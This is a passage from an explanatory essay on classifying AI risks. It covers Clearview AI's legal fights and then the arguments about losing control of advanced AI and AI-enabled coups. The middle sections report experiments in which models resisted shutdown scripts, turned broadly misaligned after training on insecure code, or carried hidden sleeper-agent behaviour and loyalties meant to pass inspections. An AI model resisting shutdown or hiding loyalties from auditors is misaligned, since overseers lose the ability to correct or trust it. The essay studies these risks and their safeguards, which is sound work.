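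The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025. It decided that a private company does not fall outside the GDPR merely because its customers perform state functions. It also read "behavioural monitoring" broadly, so that the term can include automated collecting, sorting and storing of data that someone may later use to profile a person, even if no human is watching. The law also covers a company whose processing is related to monitoring that somebody else does.

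The Upper Tribunal had ruled only on jurisdiction, so it sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine and the order were justified. Before that could happen, Clearview got permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal began hearing the case on 19 October 2026. Clearview argues that the law covers only companies that do the monitoring themselves. The ICO replies that collecting and organising the photographs is monitoring, and cites Clearview's promotional material, which offered intelligence about "behavioral trends". Privacy International, a campaign group, says that serving foreign police does not exempt a company, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

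A Canadian court went further than the British ones. On 18 February 2026 the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld the provincial privacy commissioner's finding that Clearview had broken the province's privacy law. That law requires consent, except for "publicly available" information. *Beyond BC* (2026), by the law firm BLG, explains that the court accepted the commissioner's narrow reading of this exemption. A company therefore can't assume it may collect and analyse a photograph without consent just because anyone can look at it.

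Most of the American cases have ended in settlements. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is an unusually strong law that lets people sue over the handling of their biometric data. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to sue Clearview and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois law, and requires an opt-out programme for the state's residents. According to Clearview, which admitted no liability, the settlement allows it to continue selling to government agencies and to sell companies its algorithm without the database.

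A separate class action covered everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the parties agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million on a January 2024 valuation. None of the eight people originally representing the class accepted this, and four others replaced them. A district court approved the deal in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval on 13 July 2026. Residents of Illinois would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one, though nobody had negotiated separately for that last group.

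The Seventh Circuit didn't object to letting Clearview's business continue. It said the objectors had not identified any statute that the company's current practices "clearly violate". That is weaker than finding the practices legal. The judges were deciding whether a compromise was fair, and no trial had tested the claims.

### Which orders Clearview obeyed

Clearview has mostly complied where American law could reach it and resisted foreign regulators. According to the Seventh Circuit, it has served only government agencies and their contractors since the ACLU settlement at the latest. When new biometric privacy laws required it, the company extended its opt-out programme to other states or left them. Some of this required little change, because Clearview had already decided to drop commercial clients two years before the ACLU settlement, and one of its lawyers said at the time that it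 would "make no changes to its current business model".

The Dutch orders would have required Clearview to make a real change. The Dutch regulator said that the violations continued after its investigation, so it threatened up to €5.1 million in further penalties, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Clearview never filed an objection, so it lost its right to appeal. Its chief legal officer instead called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over 'Illegal Database'* (2024). An August 2025 update to Werner's *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (2024), a company blog post, says that the fine was still unpaid, which is consistent with Clearview's position.

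Clearview says that the British deletion order would put it out of business, even though the order concerns only one country. A photograph of a face doesn't show where the person lives, and the First-tier Tribunal had to infer from the size of the database that UK residents were in it. If Clearview can't reliably pick them out, it may have to choose between deleting far more than the order requires and ignoring the order.

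The Dutch regulator also warned Dutch organisations that they are not allowed to use Clearview, and said it would investigate whether it could fine the company's directors personally. The regulator's chairman told NL Times that directors could be liable if they knew of the violations and had the power to stop them but did not.

### Misuse by whose standard?

Defining misuse as unethical use leaves open who decides what is unethical. For Clearview, the standard could come from at least four sources: the law, the websites it scraped, the people in the photographs, or a more general moral judgement.

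The law provides written rules and remedies, but the same act can be lawful for one person's face and unlawful for another's. Suppose Clearview's crawler copies a public holiday photograph of two friends, one living in Utrecht and the other in Ohio, and makes a vector from each face. The Dutch regulator has found that processing the first friend's face in this way is illegal. The second friend has, at best, what the Seventh Circuit considered a speculative claim. If misuse means illegal use, copying the photograph is misuse of one face and perhaps not of the other. New laws can also change the answer. New York's state senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026, and if it becomes law, Clearview may have to change what it does with New Yorkers' faces.

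The scraped sites' terms of service are another possible standard. Large social networks commonly forbid automated scraping, so Clearview looks bad by this standard. In the best-known case in which a platform's rules mattered, the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users from a researcher who had collected it through a personality quiz. Facebook's rules at the time let the quiz collect information about quiz takers' friends, but did not allow the researcher to pass the data on.

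That case also shows why terms of service are a poor guide to ethics. The researcher broke Facebook's rules only when he handed over the data, but the friends, who had never seen the quiz, had reason to object earlier. A platform writes its rules partly to protect its own business, and it can permit things that its users would hate. Clearview, by contrast, took photographs directly from public pages. The American plaintiffs did not accuse it of hacking or of tricking anyone into sharing pictures.

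The people photographed have the most direct complaint. Many did not upload the pictures themselves, and someone in the background of a stranger's photograph may not know it exists. An opt-out helps only people who have heard of Clearview. But the people in the database don't all have the same interests. Clearview says its system has helped solve thousands of cases, including homicides and crimes against children, and the district court noted that the system had also helped clear people who were wrongly accused. A defendant cleared by a face search might be glad that a stranger's photograph was in the database. If one person's refusal made the whole system misuse, almost every large collection of data would count as misuse too.

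British Columbia's law comes closest to combining these standards. Even when an exemption from consent applies, a company may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. A court can therefore consider both where the company found the data and whether its purpose is appropriate, which is the question that the definition of misuse depends on. Reasonable people still disagree about police surveillance, so the standard doesn't settle the dispute.

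By that test, there is a good case for calling Clearview's conduct misuse. The company put an enormous number of people who were suspected of nothing into a permanent police line-up, and most had no practical way to refuse. The case is stronger for its early years, when shops could search the database, than for its current business, where someone who gives more weight to solved murders could reasonably disagree. By contrast, hardly anyone disputes that the Tempe crash was unintended. Classifying a case as misuse therefore requires a moral judgement that classifying one as an accident does not.

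### Deliberate, but hardly malicious

Clearview's product worked as its designers intended. The crawlers found faces, the software matched them, and customers received names. No technical fault was relevant to the Dutch decision. Better accuracy would, if anything, worsen the loss of privacy, because more strangers would become identifiable.

There is also little sign that the company set out to hurt the people in its database. It wanted to sell a useful tool, first to businesses and then to police. Its own account of its motives is self-serving, of course, but neither the Dutch findings nor the Seventh Circuit's opinion depends on a wish to cause harm. By 2024 Clearview certainly knew that several regulators considered its conduct illegal. Continuing anyway may be defiant, or it may reflect a sincere belief that foreign law does not apply, but neither is the same as malice. A customer could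 still use the search maliciously, for instance to find a former partner in hiding. (A government that used it to hold on to power would raise a much larger problem, which belongs with the long-term cases.)

This is why "misuse" is a better label for the cell than Avin's narrower "malicious use", which would leave Clearview without an obvious place on the grid.

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, object to the word "misuse", arguing that it "implies deliberate agency" and so ignores the many failures that come from accidental oversights. They were criticizing a 1989 diagram of ways to misuse computers, which had no branch for honest mistakes. They replaced it with four levels of human intention: accidental, negligent, intentional and malicious. An intentional failure is one that somebody causes deliberately but without malice, possibly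 hoping for a better result.

A defender of the grid can accept most of this. The grid already has an accident column for oversights, so "misuse" doesn't have to cover them. Clearview scraped 30 billion photographs deliberately, so the word fits its case as long as the intent it implies concerns the use and not the harm. In Scott and Yampolskiy's terms the case is intentional, which is roughly misuse without malice.

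The objection still applies to some extent to the smaller violations. Clearview failed to answer two requests for access. It may have decided to ignore such requests, or an employee may have lost two emails. The first would be misuse and the second carelessness, but the published summary of the Dutch decision treats both failures simply as breaches. Someone filling in the grid has to decide which it was, although a regulator can fine a company without doing so.

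Scott and Yampolskiy also face the problem of whose standards to apply. They count Chinese software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre as an AI failure, although they acknowledge that it works exactly as intended. Their reason is that "many western observers" would consider the consequences socially harmful. They are open about whose judgement they are using, but observers elsewhere might classify the software differently.

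### One company or a whole market?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead list "privacy erosion" among AI's possible structural effects, alongside monopolies and lost jobs, because AI may make data easier to collect, distribute and sell. When collecting a face costs almost nothing, every company that could profit from faces has a reason to collect them, and a company that refuses may lose business to one that doesn't. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that privacy erosion could also be malicious, so they don't claim that it is always structural.

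Their argument suggests testing whether the danger would be much smaller if one actor had behaved differently. If it would be about the same, the cause is probably structural. If Clearview had never existed, the photographs would still be public, and other companies could still have written crawlers and trained face recognition software. Large companies were already collecting biometric data for their own purposes. The Seventh Circuit lists settlements of claims under the Illinois law by Facebook ($650 million), Google ($100 million), TikTok ($92 million) and Snap ($35 million). A settlement doesn't prove wrongdoing, but one company's bad character can't easily explain so many similar claims.

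However, Clearview made choices that others did not. It describes its database as the largest known one of its kind, which suggests that the low cost of collecting photographs had not by itself pushed its competitors as far. Clearview also let outsiders identify a stranger in the street, which is different from a company scanning the faces of its own users. So the structural account explains why someone was likely to build such a search engine, and the misuse account explains why regulators had good reason to pursue the company that did.

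The two accounts lead to different remedies. An order against Clearview deals with one database, while a law that makes collecting faces expensive changes the incentives for every company considering the same business, whatever its intentions. The Illinois law allows $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. At the lower rate, and with one violation per person, successful claims by 225,000 of the state's more than 12 million residents would equal Clearview's entire estimated value of $225 million.

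The failed class settlement would have created the opposite incentive, because everyone in the class would have had a financial interest in Clearview's success, and their lawyers would have earned more the better the company did. The objectors complained that the settlement made people's compensation depend on the continued growth of the business they were suing to stop. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that brought their appeal, said it effectively required them to endorse that business. The Seventh Circuit did not think this made the deal unfair, given how uncertain the legal claims were and how little cash Clearview had.

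## Long-term accident: losing control of an advanced AI system

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the only book in Avin's long-term accident cell, describes the danger of losing control of an advanced AI system. People build a highly capable system, discover that it is pursuing an aim they did not intend, and can no longer correct it or switch it off. This has never happened on a catastrophic scale, so the case for taking the danger seriously rests on an argument and on laboratory evidence from much weaker systems.

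### From a chess robot to a catastrophe

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument at a conference in March 2008. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) asked his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so a robot that picks whatever action leads to the most chess will try to stay on. Extra energy and computing power would also help it play, and its goal gives no weight to the people who needed them. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

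*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, defined these "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro thought careful design could prevent the harm, but he claimed that harmless-looking goals alone do not make a system harmless.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into two theses that also appear in his book. One concerns the goals that a very intelligent system could have, and the other concerns what it would do to achieve them. Neither thesis alone leads to a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a fuller version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

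1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI agents that are powerful enough to matter.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build agents with the right aims than agents that merely look good enough to release.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's future.

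An argument like this can deserve attention even if every step is doubtful. If each of the six claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a probability of 0.8⁶ ≈ 26%. At 50% each, it would be about 1.6%. Most of the dispute is about whether advanced systems will end up with the wrong aims, and whether systems with the wrong aims will seek power.

### Can a very capable system have a foolish goal?

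Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent system could therefore have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replies that if David Hume was right, the being's moral beliefs would not move it to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, a strong enough desire could override a moral belief. A brilliant planner might also lack whatever else moral understanding requires. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man may be irrational,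 but he could still be excellent at planning.

These replies show only that such a system is possible. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) pointed out, Bostrom's defence appeals to stable, overwhelming final goals, and he claims only that someone could program a machine to have them. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. A critic can accept all this and still expect AI companies to build systems with decent values.

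Language models have made that expectation more reasonable, because models trained on huge amounts of human writing pick up a good deal of human morality. In 2012, Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. Thorstad tested whether a language model had picked up such values, using a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a machine is told to cure cancer quickly, so it gives everyone tumours to run more trials. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were superintelligent. It answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

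*AGI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR AI, gives a good reply by distinguishing understanding what people want from trying to provide it. A system that knows the speaker prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla could blackmail him by threatening to buy vanilla unless he pays it $10. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understands what people want, but much weaker evidence of what a more powerful system would do. The answer does make Russell's scenario less likely in one respect, since a system that understands instructions won't infect everyone by misreading them.

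### Resources and the off switch

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue the same useful intermediate goals. Avin's lecture uses the term "convergent instrumental goals" for these. Bostrom's examples include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Russell's short version is that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", as quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022).

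Giving the system a modest goal may not help. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to check that there are 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it will continue. Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily get resources or that face rivals of similar power.

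Thorstad objects that the thesis is often used to support a much stronger conclusion. Even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, still less that they will do so to the point where humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system with several goals could have similar reasons for restraint.

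Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the argument mathematically in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room where it can choose among three others and stay with its favourite. The four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways, and shutdown comes first in only 6 of them. The agent would avoid shutdown in the other 18, or 75%, and in this sense "most" goals favour staying on.

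Thorstad responds by replacing shutdown with Dreamland, his name for a set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, the same method puts a Dreamland state first in 9/12 of the rankings, again 75%. So either developers could make most agents harmless by adding enough Dreamland states, or counting outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad leans toward the second conclusion. He also points out that training does not pick goals at random. A person could do many terrible things to an old lady crossing the road, but the number of possibilities doesn't make a decent person likely to do any of them.

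The philosopher Dmitri Gallow considered agents with randomly chosen desires and found some bias towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave more options later. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes him as concluding that "we should not give better than even odds" that such agents would seek to survive.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He agrees that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but shows that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, a factory may be more useful than a laboratory for making paperclips but less useful for developing a vaccine. The thesis is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an option that lets it bring about any outcome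 is at least as good as every alternative, whatever its goals.

One reason to keep this argument in the long-term row is that it is of little use for predicting what a chatbot will do next, and is more relevant to a system that could realistically overpower everyone who might stop it. Its other goals could restrain even such a system, so the risk depends heavily on what it has learned to value.

### A gardener with a bucket on its head

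Developers can give a system the wrong goal by poorly specifying what they want, as with the cleaning robot that switches off its own vision. Thorstad describes a simulated gardening agent that was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

For example, suppose the garden has ten plants, and even a hard-working agent always leaves two of them dry. The agent loses one point per hour for each dry plant it sees. Over 24 hours, it loses 2 × 24 = 48 points if it waters, but none if it wears the bucket, because it sees no dry plants even though all ten dry out.

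If the owner comes back after 12 hours and removes the bucket, the agent would lose 2 × 12 = 24 points over the rest of the day, even if it could immediately restore eight of the plants. A simple agent can't anticipate the owner's return, so the worst result is a ruined crop, but a much more capable agent could anticipate it and would score higher by preventing it. The bad objective puts the agent in conflict with its owner, and the more capable the agent is, the harder it is for the owner to win.

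A system can also have the right objective but learn an aim that works in training and fails elsewhere. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to value collecting keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Checking the reward formula would not have revealed the problem.

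Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they will grow into catastrophes. Many of the examples come from very simple systems, and he expects broad training to make strange aims less likely. No known example comes close to the degree of error that the argument requires.

He is right about the examples, but broad training has not removed the problem. The FAR AI talk describes research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever a user thinks. Developers had often tried to prevent it, and training on human ratings made some forms worse. Sycophancy is far less serious than a takeover, but it shows that a model can understand what its developers want and still learn to do something else. Correcting bad behaviour once it appears may not be enough. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that punishing a system for visible power-seeking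 could inadvertently reward it for hiding that behaviour better.

### What models have done in the laboratory

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) called the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong and the empirical evidence weak. It also cautioned that a language model may express a desire for power only because its training text contains similar statements. Since then, researchers have run experiments that study models' behavior more closely.

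*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a study of whether AI models resist being shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

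The researchers then added an instruction to allow shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its resistance rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Much of this has a fairly innocent explanation. The models had a task to finish, and nobody had told them that shutdown mattered more. According to Thorstad, a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that they could comply by continuing to request problems. Telling the models why they were being shut down also eliminated it, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad adds that this was a single task in which no model could do significant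 harm, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. The three most resistant models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) attributes findings of this kind to goal-directed activity combined with tools and awareness of the situation, rather than to a survival instinct. That fits Omohundro's chess robot, which also had no fear of death. But a model that misunderstood its instructions could produce the same results, and the DeepMind retest suggests that misunderstanding explains a good part of them. The remaining 2% for Grok 4 is harder to dismiss. Most software could tolerate that error rate, but here it means 20 failures in every 1,000 attempts to stop a system, even after the clearest instruction the researchers tried.

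Another experiment suggests how easily a model's behaviour can change in ways its trainers did not plan. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 programming tasks, each with a sample answer that contained an unexplained security flaw. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. Some answers recommended violence, and others claimed that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

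In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce similar behaviour, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the difference comes from the intent the code appears to show. A model that learns to secretly add flaws to a user's program seems to learn something about being harmful in general. Stopping the training early would not reliably help, because the broader misalignment developed alongside the coding skill.

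The effect may also spread from model to model. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a "teacher" model misaligned by training it on the same kind of insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A company that checked such data for harmful content might not find any.

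These results support the claim that AI systems easily learn the wrong aims, but they give much less support to the claim that misaligned systems will seek power. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour they found as diffuse and not directed at a goal, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind an agent that plans competently towards one. Betley and colleagues also measured the behaviour mostly through answers to questions, and most research on this effect has used at least partly synthetic training data.

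Self-preservation is also difficult to measure. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence as singular and often qualitative. Some researchers now use one language model to grade another. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), the grader scores each response to an invented scenario from 0 to 1 for unrequested aims such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. Researchers can compare many responses this way, but the scores depend on the grader's judgement. The invented scenarios also put no one at risk, unlike the attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

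### Who is to blame for an accident?

The grid classes losing control of an AI system as an accident, because the developer presumably would not have wanted it to happen. AI researcher David Krueger attacked this label in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (30 January 2023). He expects companies to release dangerous systems negligently or recklessly, because most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. He argued that calling the resulting disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable and absolves the people who built or released the system. He also thought it would be wrong to call it misuse, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He objected mainly to presenting the two words as the only choices.

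His complaint resembles Landsberg's about the Tempe crash, but some people who replied understood the word "accident" differently. John Wentworth said it usually made him think of an obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah cited the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. Shah thought "structural", the term Krueger favours, sounds more like an excuse because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

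Krueger called this a good point. He worried that blaming developers would lead people to think developers only had to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

Steven Byrnes defended the distinction because newcomers need it. When he talks about AI killing everyone, people tend to assume that somebody wants it to, even after he has repeatedly said otherwise. He therefore wanted a term for a catastrophe that nobody intended. He added that President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant used "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter replied that road safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests that nobody is to blame. People use the word both ways, so a writer can't rely on readers to pick the intended meaning.

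Rob Bensinger thought the real problem with the word "accident" was that it sounds too minor for the destruction of the world, since people use it for things like breaking a plate. He also disliked "recklessness" as a replacement. An AI researcher who doesn't feel reckless might conclude that the warning is about somebody else, and arguments about developers' states of mind could distract from the properties of the system.

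The forum post *Proposal* recommends describing misalignment as an "accident" risk, a word Krueger dislikes, because outsiders otherwise assume that the subject is misuse. It compares misalignment to an accident with heavy machinery, which is supposed to make developers more accountable. Nobody lets a factory run dangerous machines merely because the owner means well or an expert has a brilliant safety plan; it also needs proper risk management.

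Some commenters on that post questioned the comparison. One liked the phrase for public use but noted that "accident" suggests a departure from a safe normal course, whereas with advanced AI a bad outcome may be what happens by default. Another preferred to call it war, because a factory machine does not work out how to defeat the people trying to stop it. This is a better objection than the one about blame, because safety rules for machinery assume that the hazard stays roughly the same while people study it, and the argument for loss of control is about a hazard that could respond to them.

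### Words and causes

Byrnes suggested testing how much of the dispute was about wording by asking whether Krueger would still object if a browser extension replaced every "accident" with "incident that was not specifically intended & desired" by the people who started the system.

The longer phrase would settle much of the argument about blame, because it doesn't suggest that anyone is innocent, and the main participants already agree that developers can deserve blame for a disaster they didn't want. It would also mostly resolve Bensinger's complaint. "Incident" sounds no more serious than "accident", but the writer would have to say what the incident was.

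Krueger still objected, and he and Byrnes disagreed about causes as well as wording. He thought the new phrase excluded too many of the possible risks because it implies one identifiable program that somebody starts. He also criticised a chart in which Byrnes separated the technical problem of writing a manual for safe AGI from the problem of getting everyone to follow it. Krueger thought people could coordinate to avoid building dangerous systems at all, and that this would be easier than agreeing to build them only once they were safe. Byrnes thought people might be able to delay AGI but not forever, so somebody would eventually need the manual. By the end, Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse were not a good pair for sorting the most extreme risks, though he still thought it useful to ask whether a system had done what its designers intended.

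Most of the thread is about words, but the smaller part about causes matters more for deciding what to do. If the main cause is that nobody knows how to give a system the right aims, technical research should come first. If the main cause is that companies release systems they know to be unsafe, better research may not help, because they may ignore that too.

Blame also depends partly on whether the argument is correct. Omohundro published his warning almost two decades ago, so a developer could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger. Going ahead anyway would count as reckless on the legal scale of intent if the risk was unjustified. Whether it was justified depends on how likely the catastrophe was, and so on the disputed claims about goals and power. If Thorstad is right about those claims, a developer who took reasonable precautions would have a much better defence than Krueger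 allows.

This category can include cases that begin with terrible intentions. If someone tried to use an AGI to become a dictator but failed to make it obey, Bensinger would classify the result as an accident, because that person's plans make no difference once the system is out of control.

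## Long-term misuse: using advanced AI to seize or keep power

A would-be dictator using an AI system that obeys is a case of long-term misuse, the cell where Avin typed a sad face. The most detailed account of this danger since then is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy.

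In this account, the people most likely to try to seize power already have authority as heads of AI companies, heads of state or senior military officials. They have AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, persuading and planning, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's job. No such systems existed when the report came out in April 2025. Forethought acknowledged broad disagreement about whether they ever will, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders think they are plausible within 5 or 10 years.

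### Soldiers who don't refuse

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and any of them can refuse. Forethought thinks coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Suppose a plot needs ten unit commanders, each with a 70% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten join is 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%. If the plotter can replace eight of them with AI systems that always obey him, he needs only the other two to join, and the chance rises to 0.7² = 49%. Real officers watch each other's decisions, so they may all join or all refuse, but replacing eight commanders would still remove most of the people whose doubts could stop the plot.

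Forethought calls this "singular loyalty". A leader could want it without planning a coup, since obedient staff are convenient. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots. The army trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but doesn't make clear which comes first when the two conflict.

One proposed safeguard is to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to take part in a coup. Another is to divide command. Human officers could each control a small group of robots, or large operations could require approval from several people and possibly be subject to a court's veto. Command would have to be divided quite finely, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

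Dividing command looks sturdier than building robots to refuse illegal orders. During a coup, a president and a parliament may both claim to have the law on their side, and the robots would need some way to choose between them. If they defer to a committee, the committee can stage the coup. If they interpret the law themselves, somebody may find a loophole. An army would also have to accept weapons that sometimes disobey their commander, whereas military AI today follows instructions and leaves its human operators to judge whether those instructions are legal.

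### Loyalty that an inspector can't see

The second route is a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company first replaces human researchers with AI systems that obey him. He orders them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually an army buys weapons these systems designed. The weapons pass the army's tests because they behave normally until he gives the order.

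Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models with hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions. The experiment with number sequences suggests that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. But researchers planted those traits deliberately, and neither result comes close to showing that a loyalty would survive several generations of new systems and a military inspection.

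Forethought's main safeguard is to have people audit the model for hidden aims, with full access to its internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code that trained it. Forethought wants to build on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only question the model from outside. The result supports Forethought's case for access, though none of the teams faced a system more capable than themselves.

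Companies can also make a hidden loyalty harder to insert by assigning stages of development to different teams and having several people review all the code. A digital fingerprint, a short string computed from the finished model's parameters, would reveal later changes to the model but not a loyalty inserted during training.

An army should also buy from several suppliers that use models from different AI companies, so that they don't all rely on the same compromised model. Even then, an audit at the time of purchase may come too late, because if one company is far ahead by that point, it may be the only organisation with enough expertise to check its own systems.

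### A lead that a few people keep to themselves

Exclusive access to advanced AI would be dangerous even if no army had bought an AI weapon. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system, provided the system used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American worker. Forethought estimates that together the copies would be equivalent to 5 million to 50 billion people.

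The two ends of that range support very different conclusions. The world has about 20 million full-time-equivalent research and development workers. The low estimate is a quarter of that number, and the high estimate is 2,500 times that number. At the high end, a few people could design weapons and build them in automated factories, with no human workers to raise the alarm. They could also hack into the army's existing robots, or get better political advice than all their opponents.

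A few people could gain control of that much labour because rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number of leading AI projects, and automation could let a project's leaders do without the employees who now use its best models. One project's small lead might also grow quickly. Davidson gives a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the four months after AI takes over AI research.

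The remedy is to let more people see what the leading projects' models can do and use those models. Forethought wants companies to reveal their models' capabilities to employees, independent auditors and legislators from all major parties. It also advises against a single national AI project unless other dangers make one necessary.

Restricting access is the usual remedy for misuse, but it can make a coup easier if only a few executives have a dangerous tool. Forethought proposes a compromise between sharing and restricting access that depends on the capability. It recommends releasing most planning tools to the public, giving hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, under supervision, and having several government bodies oversee weapons research. A company therefore has to consider who would misuse a tool, as well as whether it could be misused, before deciding to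 share or restrict it.

### Why such a regime might last

A government already in power could use the same technology to keep it. Totalitarian regimes have rarely lasted more than a few decades. They tend to end because of internal resistance, war or trouble over the succession, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024). In Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether such regimes are inherently short-lived or whether this was a lucky accident. If it was luck, a future regime might learn how to survive indefinitely.

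AI could weaken resistance to a regime by making surveillance much more thorough. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* presents security expert Bruce Schneier's point that cameras and phone taps used to produce far more material than police could examine. AI can search a whole city's calls and footage for one person. It can also search old recordings for what that person did before anyone suspected them. Autonomous weapons could enforce the regime's orders, and strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

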